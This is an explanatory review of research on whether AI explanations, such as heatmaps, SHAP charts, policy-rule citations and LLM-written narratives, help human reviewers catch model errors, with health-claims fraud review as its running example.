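*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. An online survey described nine patients with acute respiratory failure, giving their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

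Clinicians assessed the first two patients without any AI output, to measure their baseline accuracy. For the next six, they also saw a model's ratings for the three diseases. The model was reasonably accurate for three of these patients and deliberately biased for the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older, according to the university's own account by Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

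The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each of the model's predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. The heatmap marked the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. With the biased models, it marked features unrelated to the disease, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

| Model output shown | Change from baseline accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
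|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Baseline accuracy was 73.0 percent (95 percent interval 68.3 to 77.8). Each clinician made nine judgements with a biased model, three for each of three patients, so a fall of 11.3 points amounts to about one extra mistake per clinician.

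With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps could have done slight harm, had no effect, or helped by up to 7 points, which would still leave the clinicians about 4 points below their baseline. The improvement was not much smaller with the accurate model, at 1.5 points. If the heatmaps had exposed the biased models' mistakes, they should have helped much more with those models than with the accurate one.

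The medical newspaper The Hospitalist reports that most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly clear. The clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses, much as an investigator might pursue an honest provider because of a wrong flag.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the heatmaps to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was misbehaving. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34. Specialists who read X-rays all day might have understood the heatmaps better. An online survey also differs from a hospital ward, where a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient.

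The heatmap only helped the clinician notice that the marked area was irrelevant. She still had to conclude that the rating was unreliable, disregard it and diagnose the patient unaided.

### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer. The goal is complementary performance, meaning the person and the model together do better than either would alone.

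Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Suppose a model predicts that the maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the model or solve the maze herself. If the model draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time than finding a route. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

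Even a poor model can help when its answers are this easy to check. In another of their examples, a model sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10 percent of the time, while a person working alone is right 80 percent of the time. If its explanations let her recognise every correct answer, she can accept those and work out the rest herself:

team accuracy = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 percent

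Some explanations allow only part of this checking. If a drawn route crosses a wall, a person can tell that it fails, but not whether another route exists. If the question is which of three exits is closest, one drawn route is little help. Fok and Weld expect a person would need to see the shortest route to each one.

Feature attributions usually describe how the model reached its answer and give no way to check whether the answer is correct. They can reveal a model that relies on something absurd, but Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. A model can be wrong for a believable reason, so a reviewer who reads the explanation won't notice the error. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case a reviewer who rejects its answer because of the explanation rejects a correct one. Even a reviewer who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch.

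The argument also explains why heatmaps helped the radiologists but not Jabbour's clinicians. The radiologists could check the marked spot for a lesion. A mark on an irrelevant part of the X-ray gave the clinicians a reason to distrust the model, but didn't help them decide whether the patient had pneumonia.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanations did not allow verification in 24 of them, including one of the payment-fraud trials, and none of the 24 clearly achieved complementary performance because of the explanations. The other five did allow verification, and all five achieved complementary performance. The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable when the outcomes were already known. Four of the five successes involved answering questions and the fifth involved mazes, so the table provides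 little evidence about whether the theory holds for messier work.

Fok and Weld also claim that, for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. A reason the model never used can still help a reviewer if it leads her to the record that settles the case. That seems right for the reviewer, but an accused provider may also want to know why the model flagged it, and a reason the model never used would mislead the provider. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can have other uses, such as audits and legal compliance.

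### Two flags compared

Two invented flags show the difference in health claims. The first reads "two mutually exclusive codes billed on one day". Alder Street has billed a first assessment and a repeat assessment for the same patient on 3 June, and the payer's rules allow only one of them per day. A reviewer can check this in a few minutes, with no knowledge of statistics, by reading the codes and dates on the claim and looking up the rule. If the dates differ or an exception applies, she finds out just as quickly that the flag is wrong.

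Clais, a system whose explanations cite the policy rule that a claim breaks, is meant to help a reviewer check the claim against that rule. This check can establish only that the claim breaks a billing rule, not that anyone was dishonest.

The second flag is labeled "billing pattern unlike peers" and lists 30 billed visits per patient at Alder Street, compared with 12 at similar clinics. The reviewer can check these figures quickly too, and they are correct. But they are equally consistent with invented visits and with real visits by stroke patients, so she has verified the reason for the flag but still doesn't know whether the claims were false.

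To find out, she needs evidence from outside the billing data. Reading the notes for all 2,400 visits at ten minutes each would take 400 hours, while a random sample of 60 would take ten. Even then, a missing note would not prove that a visit never happened.

A better explanation could reduce this work without telling the reviewer more about the model's calculations. It could list the 30 new patients, so that she could phone a few of them and ask about their visits. It could also describe what she would expect to find if the visits were false, unnecessary or legitimate.

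Payers shouldn't favour flags just because they are easy to check. A clinic can follow every coding rule while billing for visits that never happened, so a system that flags only code conflicts would miss the fraud.

### When explanations reduced overreliance

The best evidence for explanations comes from an experiment with mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. If so, people don't inevitably accept wrong advice, and overreliance should fall when an explanation makes checking much easier.

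Across five studies, 731 online participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

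The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than the suggestion alone, probably because people had to match each word to a square. When the software turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. Overreliance also fell when the researchers raised the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents.

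Investigating a provider is like solving the experiment's largest maze, because checking without help takes so long. A good explanation could therefore save an investigator a lot of effort. But every wrong suggestion in the experiment came with a visible error, such as a route through a wall, and a SHAP chart for an honest clinic flagged by mistake has no equivalent. The results for written directions also suggest that turning such charts into sentences may not make them easier to check, since a reader still has to match each sentence to the provider's claims.

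The effect of the bonus suggests that the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment, too, may have checked the model less carefully than they would at work, because they had no real patients to protect. But on a busy ward they might have less time to check.

Explanations can help people decide when to use a model. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts in two paid experiments could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. But the task did not require participants to spot mistakes in individual outputs.

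Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2023), in *The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis*, found signs that viewing several complementary explanations in sequence can improve accuracy. Their participants were machine-learning experts who judged predictions of acute kidney injury, and the baseline was a single explanation rather than none. It is hard to know whether the same sequence would help claims reviewers or give them more charts to misinterpret.

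An experiment on legal review is closer to the work of a claims reviewer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who reviewed requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant fails to respond. An AI assistant gave a recommendation on each legal requirement. People working alone did worse than the assistant on every requirement, but people working with it generally did better than either people or the assistant alone. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some.

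This result shows that reviewers need not be passive. The study compared people who had the assistant with people who had no help, so it cannot show how much any explanation contributed. Each requirement is also a narrow question about a case, so it is probably more like the flag for conflicting codes than the flag for unusual billing.

### Better scores without better judgement

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that people did better with an AI and its explanations than with no support, but only slightly better than with the AI's output alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

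The type of explanation did not make a significant difference on its own. Fok and Weld's argument may explain this, because the same type can let people check an answer in one task and be useless in another. For example, a reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted biography, but cannot tell from highlighted praise in a film review whether the critic liked the film, because the verdict may come at the end.

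Even a real gain in accuracy may not mean that people are better at catching a model's mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that accuracy can rise either because people accept correct advice more often or because they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Its review of earlier experiments reports that explanations make people accept more advice without improving their ability to tell the difference.

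Suppose a reviewer marks each flag as valid or invalid. She accepts 70 percent of both correct and incorrect flags, and persuasive explanations raise both rates to 80 percent.

| Share of flags that are right | Accuracy when she accepts 70% | Accuracy when she accepts 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% |
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38% | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% |

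The explanations seem to work with the better model, but they do harm with the worse one, even though she behaves the same way in both cases. Health-claims models may be closer to the worse model in the second row. For example, only about one in every 110 flags from Johnson and Khoshgoftaar's classifier matched a fraud label.

Fok and Weld add that a person can rely on a model sensibly and still accept a wrong answer. They would judge her by whether she relies on the model when it is likely to outperform her. To do that, a reviewer needs to know how often similar flags have been right, which is what the payment-fraud analysts asked for.

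Reviews of medical research disagree about how often explanations help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies that measured their effect on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnostic performance with explanations in 23 of 34 studies and no significant change in four.

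Much of this gap may come from what the studies compared. The imaging review relies mostly on comparisons of clinicians' accuracy before and after they received help. In one example, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent when clinicians got help from an AI, including explanations, but the AI's answer alone might have produced the same rise. In Jabbour's experiment, a before-and-after comparison would have shown a 4.4-point gain from the accurate model with heatmaps, but the model produced a 2.9-point gain without them.

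### What clinicians prefer

Developers often choose explanations by asking users which they like. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten experienced clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to compare three kinds of explanation. Two models predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed or could go home. One was a Bayesian network, an interpretable model that links the features by probabilities. The other was more complex, and the clinicians saw its output explained in two ways, by SHAP and by AraucanaXAI, which builds a small decision tree around the patient's case.

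Each clinician saw ten real cases and rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped with the decision. The clinicians preferred SHAP for its simplicity. Explanations they rated as more understandable also tended to be rated as more helpful.

The researchers had chosen the cases so that five of the ten predictions each clinician saw were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were. They still agreed with 86 percent of the predictions on average. Correct predictions could account for at most 50 of those 86 percentage points, so at least 36 points came from wrong predictions. The clinicians therefore accepted at least 72 percent of the wrong predictions on average.

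A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic. Some of those decisions may have been debatable, so agreeing with the model was not necessarily a mistake. The clinicians also saw the correct predictions first, which could have encouraged trust, and all of them saw explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations caused the agreement. It does show that high usefulness ratings are poor evidence that people are catching errors. Achmea's experts gave similarly favourable opinions of explanations that contradicted each other.

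SHAP also passed the study's faithfulness test because its explanations matched the complex model's predicted class in all 50 cases, including those the model got wrong.

Some users may not read an explanation when they already agree with the model. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician said they might open an explanation if the AI's risk score conflicted with their own impression, but probably not if the two matched. If other users behave this way, they won't read the explanation when they and the model make the same mistake. For example, an investigator who already distrusts a clinic would have little reason to check the explanation when the model flags it.

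### Finding mistakes across many flags

Explanations may be more useful to the people who maintain a model than to those who act on a single output. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Examining how it worked showed that a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. The association was real, but the predictions could fail at a hospital where priests visited at other times. A developer can remove such a feature before anyone relies on the model, whereas a doctor looking at one patient's prediction would have to notice it and then decide what to do.

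*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* cites research in which explanations were ineffective at finding misleading correlations. It also cites work that recommends thorough testing on internal and external data as a more direct safeguard. Jabbour likewise told The Hospitalist that researchers should look for biased behaviour before a model is used.

A payer with records of past reviews can test whether its explanations distinguish correct flags from incorrect ones. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests comparing the features that contribute most to correct predictions with those that contribute most to incorrect ones, and warns that the two sets may overlap.

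Suppose reviewers have examined 100 flags, found improper billing behind 60 and cleared the other 40. If visits per patient was the top feature for 70 percent of each group, it was the top feature for 42 confirmed flags and 28 cleared ones. A new flag with that explanation has a 60 percent chance (42 in 70) of being right, the same as for flags overall. Now suppose billing for more than 24 hours of care in a day was the top feature for 12 confirmed flags and one cleared flag. A new flag with that explanation would have about a 92 percent chance (12 in 13) of being right, though 13 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

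## Clais: explanations that cite the policy rule a claim breaks

Professional investigators have to connect a suspicious claim to specific text in a policy document, which a list of feature shares doesn't provide. Marco Luca Sbodio and colleagues at IBM designed Clais to start from the policy text. Their 2024 paper, *Collaborative artificial intelligence system for investigation of healthcare claims compliance*, describes how Clais turns policy documents into rules, lets experts correct the rules, checks claims against them and shows which rule each flagged claim breaks.

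Payers already use many billing rules. Experts usually write these rules by hand from the policy, turn them into database programs, and repeat the work whenever the policy changes. Clais produces a first draft of the rules for the experts.

### From a policy sentence to a flag

One dental policy pays for a periodic oral evaluation, a routine check-up, once in six months. Clais turns that sentence into flags in six steps:

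1. It extracts the text from the policy document and marks the words that name a service, a quantity or a period. An ontology guides this step. This is a formal vocabulary, designed with investigators, that lists the conditions a rule can contain and the values each condition can take.
2. It uses the grammar of the sentence to link the marked words into a rule with three conditions: the service is a periodic oral evaluation, the limit is one, and the period is six months. It discards rules that contradict themselves, such as one that makes the same service both payable and not payable.
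3. An expert sees the rule beside the original sentence and corrects or approves it. If Clais missed a rule, she can build it from a library of conditions.
4. Clais reverses the approved rule so that it describes a violation, which here means two or more evaluations in the period. It also converts six months into a window of 180 days.
5. It puts each patient's claims in date order, keeps those for the service in question and checks every window. It flags a claim that breaks the rule in at least one window.
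6. An investigator sees the totals for each rule, the flagged claim within the patient's history, and a sentence that explains the violation.

The fourth step slightly changes the rule, because six months usually last longer than 180 days. A patient's check-ups on 1 March and 30 August are within six months of each other but 182 days apart, so they don't fall in the same 180-day window. The expert would not notice this by comparing the rule with the policy sentence, because Clais converts the period after she approves the rule.

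### What a reader can check

In the paper's example, the investigator's screen shows "D4355 and D1110 are mutually exclusive within 1 day(s)". D4355 is the dental procedure code for removing heavy deposits so that the dentist can examine the teeth properly, and D1110 is the code for a routine adult cleaning. Suppose a dentist bills D4355 on 3 June and D1110 for the same patient on 4 June.

| Question | Where the reader can find the answer |
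|---|---|
| Did the dentist bill both codes for this patient? | The claims on the screen |
| How far apart were the dates? | The claims on the screen |
| Does the policy exclude this pair of codes? | The policy passage behind the rule |
| Does "within 1 day" include the next day? | The wording of the policy, since the message could mean either |
| Does an exception apply? | The rest of the policy |
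| Did the patient receive both treatments? | Dental records, or the patient |
| Did the dentist know that the claim broke the rule? | Interviews and earlier correspondence |

Clais gives the information needed for the first three answers and a starting point for the next two, so this flag is as quick to check as the one for Alder Street's two assessment codes.

The accused dentist can use the same message to reply that he billed the second code for another patient, or that the policy allows an exception. Showing him the rule also reveals little new information, because the policy already states which claims will be paid. Telling him how many visits he can bill before a model flags him would reveal more.

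The message is faithful to the rule that Clais ran, but that rule may not match the policy. The researchers found two errors of this kind. In one, the policy pays for an evaluation of children under three once every six months, but Clais set the maximum age at three and so included three-year-olds. A claims reviewer could catch this mistake by seeing a three-year-old's claim beside the words "under three" in the policy passage.

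The other policy pays for complete and partial dentures once every five years, but the extracted rule covered only partial dentures. Clais would never flag a second set of complete dentures under this rule. Someone who reviews only flags would have no reason to suspect a problem, so the expert who approves the rule has to catch the omission.

### How accurately Clais extracted the rules

Sbodio and colleagues tested the extraction on dental policies from Iowa and Colorado. Investigators had written 141 reference rules for these policies, 90 for Iowa and 51 for Colorado. Of the 141, 112 limited how often or how much a provider could bill for a service, 25 excluded pairs of services, and four listed services that the policy did not cover.

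Precision, the share of extracted rules that matched a reference rule, was 0.74. Recall, the share of reference rules that Clais found, was 0.71. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = (2 × 0.74 × 0.71) / (0.74 + 0.71) = 0.72

In round numbers, Clais found 100 of the 141 rules, missed 41, and produced another 35 that matched nothing.

These figures count partial matches. An extracted rule counted as found if it came from the right passage and shared at least one condition and value with the reference rule. A rule that named the right service but allowed two check-ups a year instead of one every six months would count. The researchers chose this measure because experts find it easier to repair a faulty rule than to write a new one. It suits measuring how much work Clais saves, but an F1 of 0.72 does not mean that 72 percent of the rules were ready to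 use.

A second test, on claims, used 20 of the reference rules. Clais extracted 18 of them, and experts judged that 11 of the 18 needed no correction. The other seven lacked a condition or contained a wrong value. Recall was 0.90 on these 20 rules, compared with 0.71 on the full set, so they were probably easier than average for Clais to extract.

### Why Clais beat the machine-learning models

For the claims test, experts wrote a program for each of the 20 rules and ran it on a commercial database that included 44.9 million dental claims. The programs marked 421,321 claims (0.94 percent) as violations. Sbodio and colleagues then measured how well Clais's rules found the same claims.

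Before the experts corrected them, the 18 extracted rules had a median F1 of 1.0, and the middle half of the scores ran from 0.83 to 1.0. After the corrections, the middle half all scored 1.0. Clais also significantly outperformed two machine-learning models that the researchers trained on the marked claims. One used gradient boosting, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, and the other was a neural network designed for sequences.

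Clais was scored against answers produced by the experts' rules, which gives a rule system a large advantage. Suppose an expert writes a program that marks the second check-up in any six-month period, and Clais extracts the same rule from the policy. Both mark the same claims, so Clais scores 1.0. It would get the same score if every marked claim were a clerical error, or if the database were full of invented patients whose claims obeyed all 20 rules.

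The machine-learning models had a harder task because they had to learn each rule from examples. The neural network performed very poorly even though it received each patient's earlier claims and the gaps between them. The gradient-boosting model had no prepared feature such as "days since the last check-up", which would have made this rule easy to learn. Sbodio and colleagues argue that preparing such features for every rule would take as much work as programming the rule directly. This is a good argument for using Clais where a written rule exists, but it does not show that rules detect fraud better than machine learning.

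Gradient boosting scored higher than Clais on two rules, the one with the wrong age limit and the one with the missing dentures. A fairer test of fraud detection would use claims that investigators had checked against dental records, including claims from schemes that no rule describes.

### Fifteen professionals' opinions

The user study involved eight fraud investigators and seven data analysts. All 15 answered the same questionnaires about how useful and easy to use they expected Clais to be. Seven of the 15 had helped develop the system or its reference rules, and the other eight had a one-hour tutorial before answering.

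Fourteen of the 15 participants answered more than half of one questionnaire's six usefulness questions positively. Nine answered all six positively, including four of the eight newcomers. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups, but with so few people they could have detected only a very large one.

People were asked whether they thought the system would help them do their jobs. They did not have to decide whether a flag was right, and nobody compared Clais with a version that showed flags without explanations. Like the approval of Achmea's experts, these answers do not show whether users would notice mistakes.

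The claims test, in which experts found and corrected the faults in seven rules, provides slightly better evidence. However, these experts came from the group that had written the reference rules, so they already knew what the rules should say. A stronger test would be to give other experts rules with deliberate errors, including some that cause missed violations, and count how many errors they find.

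Some of the data analysts asked to see the database queries and the link between each condition and the fields in a claim. These details would help them catch errors they couldn't find by reading the policy passage. For example, if the software used the date a claim arrived instead of the date of treatment, it could wrongly flag two treatments a month apart for breaking a one-day rule, even though the passage and the rule were both correct.

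### The case for interpretable models

Clais displays the same rule it used to flag the claim, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent that rule. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that all models used for serious decisions about people should have this property. She wants developers to build interpretable models from the start instead of adding explanations to complex ones.

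She first argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, developers could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches 90 percent of the time, a reader doesn't know whether a given case is among the other 10 percent. An approximate explanation may be good enough for an investigator choosing which provider to look at first, but a provider whose payments have stopped is much more entitled to an exact one.

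An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while using different information from the model. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simpler model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race.

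Interpretable models also make it easier for an investigator to consider facts from outside the database. If Alder Street's score came from a short points table, she could see that no item covered the patients' diagnoses, so the score did not account for the clinic's stroke patients. With a complex score, she could not easily tell whether it accounted for them. A short rule can also describe a combination of factors directly. "Flag clinics with both many visits and top-priced codes" explains Mill Lane's flag better than two separate SHAP shares do.

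Rudin argues that complex models are often only slightly more accurate than simpler ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features, though many developers accept complex models because they expect them to be more accurate. A three-rule model that used only age and past crimes predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In her work on New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Most of the improvement came from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

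None of this evidence comes from health claims, where a single feature can have thousands of possible codes. The Clais comparison can't answer the question either, because its correct answers came from rules.

An interpretable model may also have no basis in policy. The three-rule model learned its rules from past arrests. A similar method trained on past fraud cases might produce a rule that flags any clinic with more than 25 visits per patient. Anyone could understand that rule, but there may be no policy against exceeding 25 visits. If the fraud labels came from the exclusion list, the rule would also reproduce the list's errors, though more visibly than a complex model would.

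### What written rules miss

A dentist who bills for invented patients can still follow all 141 of the Iowa and Colorado rules, because he can read the policy and bill each invented patient for one check-up every six months.

AI may make this kind of fraud easier. *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows a standard US claim form that ChatGPT completed with synthetic data. It also reports that foreign fraudsters used AI to fake recordings of Medicare patients giving consent. A fake recording would satisfy a rule that checked only whether a recording existed.

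Amador Medina and colleagues therefore propose rules as one of three layers of protection. Identity checks would come first, to keep out fake providers and stolen patient identities. Software would then check each claim against the provider's contract and clinical logic. For example, it could deny a second claim for a procedure that the contract covers once a year, or flag complex surgery at a facility without the right licence. The third layer would look for unusual patterns. The researchers have not tested this proposal on claims.

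Park and Brociner describe a similar combination at Falcon Health, where they use provider profiles alongside rules, peer comparisons, statistical models and clinical review. They add that fraud by several providers working together may not show in any one provider's billing. Finding it requires data on connections between the providers, such as shared patients.

Breaking a rule doesn't establish intent either. If the dentist billed D4355 and D1110 together again after a written warning, the warning would be evidence that he knew the rule. Clais could help find the later claims, but an investigator would still need a copy of the warning.

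Some policies are also too vague to become rules. *From Unstructured Policy to Computable Coverage* (Yu, 2026), a preprint by an employee of the health software company Zyter|TruCare, points out that the terms "medically necessary" and "reasonable" are deliberately open-ended to leave payers some discretion. A computer cannot apply them without further definitions. Clais's test rules mostly avoided this problem because they concerned quantities, dates and codes. At Alder Street, the payer would need to know whether each patient's forty-first session was necessary, which it could not determine by counting sessions.

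### Rules written by language models

Clais relies mainly on dictionaries and grammar to extract rules. Newer systems use large language models, which can handle more varied wording. Some have the model apply the policy to each case, while others use it only to translate the policy into rules that an ordinary program applies. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which reviews confidentiality agreements, takes the second approach because a model that applies the policy itself may do so differently from one document to the next. It still uses a language model to extract the facts from each agreement.

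*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* tested six models that decided 222 cases directly under South Korea's reimbursement rules. Their overall accuracy ranged from 77.9 to 88.7 percent, but they recognised only 44.6 to 70.3 percent of the cases that lacked the information needed for a decision. In claims review, a model making a similar error could confidently report a violation when a document is missing.

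Having a model write the rules doesn't guarantee better results. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) asked seven models nine questions about what a simplified hospital insurance policy covered. When each model then had to translate the policy and the questions into formal logic without guidance, accuracy fell for six of the seven, in one case from 78 to 41 percent. The policy excluded people injured in certain activities, such as firefighting, and also people aged 80 or over. One model sometimes wrote this as a single exclusion that required both conditions, so a 35-year-old injured while firefighting could claim. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better, but experts checking machine-written rules should still look for this kind of mistake.

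Rules can also lose conditions that appear elsewhere in a document. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which converts general policy documents into rules, found that processing one sentence at a time produced incomplete rules when a clause depended on the text around it, and that processing one paragraph at a time worked best.

*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes the closest recent system to Clais, though it assesses coverage rather than fraud. The system first finds the passages in a health plan that govern a procedure, using a search model trained on the judgements of about 20 professional coders. GPT-4.1 then turns the passages into rules. The reviewer sees which rule applied and which properties of the procedure triggered it, such as "is a maternity service".

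| Method | Accuracy on 814 procedures in each of seven plans |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 reads the whole plan and decides | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 writes rules from the selected passages | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 reads the selected passages and decides | 92% |

The third row shows that better passages account for the improvement from 82 to 87 percent that Pokharel and colleagues emphasise. Turning those passages into readable rules lowered accuracy by five percentage points, contrary, in this case at least, to Rudin's expectation. In 73.5 percent of the errors, the model had left a relevant property out of the rule. The rules are much cheaper to run, since they need no language model once written, and a reviewer can correct a faulty rule for all later claims.

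*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such corrections easier by dividing the translation into steps and saving the result of each. The system handles UK clinical guidelines, not claims, but similar records could help a payer find the step that introduced an error into a rule. Shift Technology, which sells claims software to insurers, advertises that its AI identifies the relevant codes and guidelines in policy documents with "pinpoint accuracy". An insurer should ask for the error rate on its own policies before relying on that.

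Clais compares claims only with policy. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also compares them with the treatment notes. An ordinary program checks quantities and incompatible codes, then a language model judges whether the notes support each service. If the model finds that the notes support or contradict the claim, it must quote them word for word. The system withholds any such judgement that has no valid quotation.

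The test covered four models and 36 invented cases in German. The system reached the correct result in 111 of 144 attempts, compared with 118 when the model did everything in one step without having to quote. Counting those from a version of the system with less detailed rules, the quotation requirement blocked 21 judgements, 19 of them correct. In one case, the notes stated that the doctor had not carried out an examination. The model correctly found a contradiction but did not quote that sentence, so the system could not reject the claim.

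A quotation gives the reviewer something specific to look up, but the software checks only that the quoted text appears in the notes, not that it is relevant. Even a one-letter quotation would pass if that letter appeared in the notes. Hölter and colleagues have not yet tested whether human reviewers would notice an irrelevant quotation.

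## Plain-language explanations written by language models

Clais can show a reviewer the rule that a claim broke, but a score from a classifier or an anomaly detector doesn't come from a written rule. Some developers therefore give the score's SHAP values to a large language model and ask it to write a paragraph for people who can't interpret a chart. Research on bank fraud includes several such systems. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which covers customers who move stolen money through their accounts, calculates 280 SHAP values per customer and passes the ten largest to a language model. *ChequeMark* (2026) describes a similar step that explains suspicious business deposits to fraud officers with no training in machine learning.

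### From two numbers to a paragraph

Software ranks the features by the size of their SHAP values and keeps the top few. It puts these in a prompt, with each feature's value, its SHAP value, a short description and often an average for comparison. It also adds an explanation of what the fraud model predicts and what SHAP values mean, and instructions on how long the text should be. The language model has no access to the fraud model, so everything it writes about the decision comes from the prompt or from its general training.

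Mill Lane, the invented clinic from the discussion of SHAP, scored 70, made up of a starting score of 10, +35 for visits per patient and +25 for top-priced codes. Suppose it bills 24 visits per patient, against 12 at comparison clinics, and uses top-priced codes on 60 percent of its claims, against 20 percent. A faithful paragraph might read:

> The model gave Mill Lane a score of 70 out of 100. It marks clinics for review if they score 50 or more, and comparison clinics score 10 on average. SHAP attributes 35 points of the 60-point difference from that average to visits per patient (24, compared with 12) and 25 points to the share of claims with top-priced codes (60 percent, compared with 20 percent). The score does not show whether the visits took place or whether the codes were correct.

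An unfaithful one might read:

> Mill Lane scored 70 out of 100, above the review threshold of 50. The main reason is that the clinic schedules 24 visits per patient, twice the usual number, to increase its income. It also bills 60 percent of its claims under top-priced codes because staff exaggerate the treatment they give.

The second paragraph lists both features in the right order, with the right numbers and directions. But nothing in the prompt shows why the clinic schedules so many visits, or that anyone exaggerated anything. An investigator may well prefer this version because the story is complete, but the clinic would read it as an accusation of fraud.

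Developers sometimes ask language models to speculate about why a feature mattered. The prompt in *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) asked for a brief suggestion for each feature. In one football example, the model guessed that many fouls reduce a team's chance of an award because people dislike aggressive play. That guess is harmless, but in a fraud report the same instruction invites guesses about motive.

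### Whether readers like and understand the text

For *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to write plausible, fluent stories of up to eight sentences based on SHAP values. The 66 lay readers found the stories convincing in 93.2 percent of their evaluations, compared with 77.8 percent for the 36 data scientists. Of the data scientists, 83.3 percent said they would use the stories to explain predictions to a general audience, but only 38.9 percent said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding. Five complained that the stories contained assumptions that were not necessarily correct.

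A convincing story can still contain a plain error. In the paper's loan example, GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lived in "their own house", although the data listed the housing as rented.

Martens and colleagues also tested comprehension. They asked 68 people to imagine working at a bank and to answer four questions about loan decisions, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
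|---|---|---|
| Which summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changes in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (counted as correct if it matched the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. People grasped the main message much better from a story, though they took about 10 percent longer. Some of the gain may have come from brevity, because the stories covered only the most important features. A short sorted list might have helped too, but the survey didn't test one. Each question also concerned a different applicant, so some cases may have been easier. The last row measures agreement with the model, so it doesn't show whether the stories led to better decisions.

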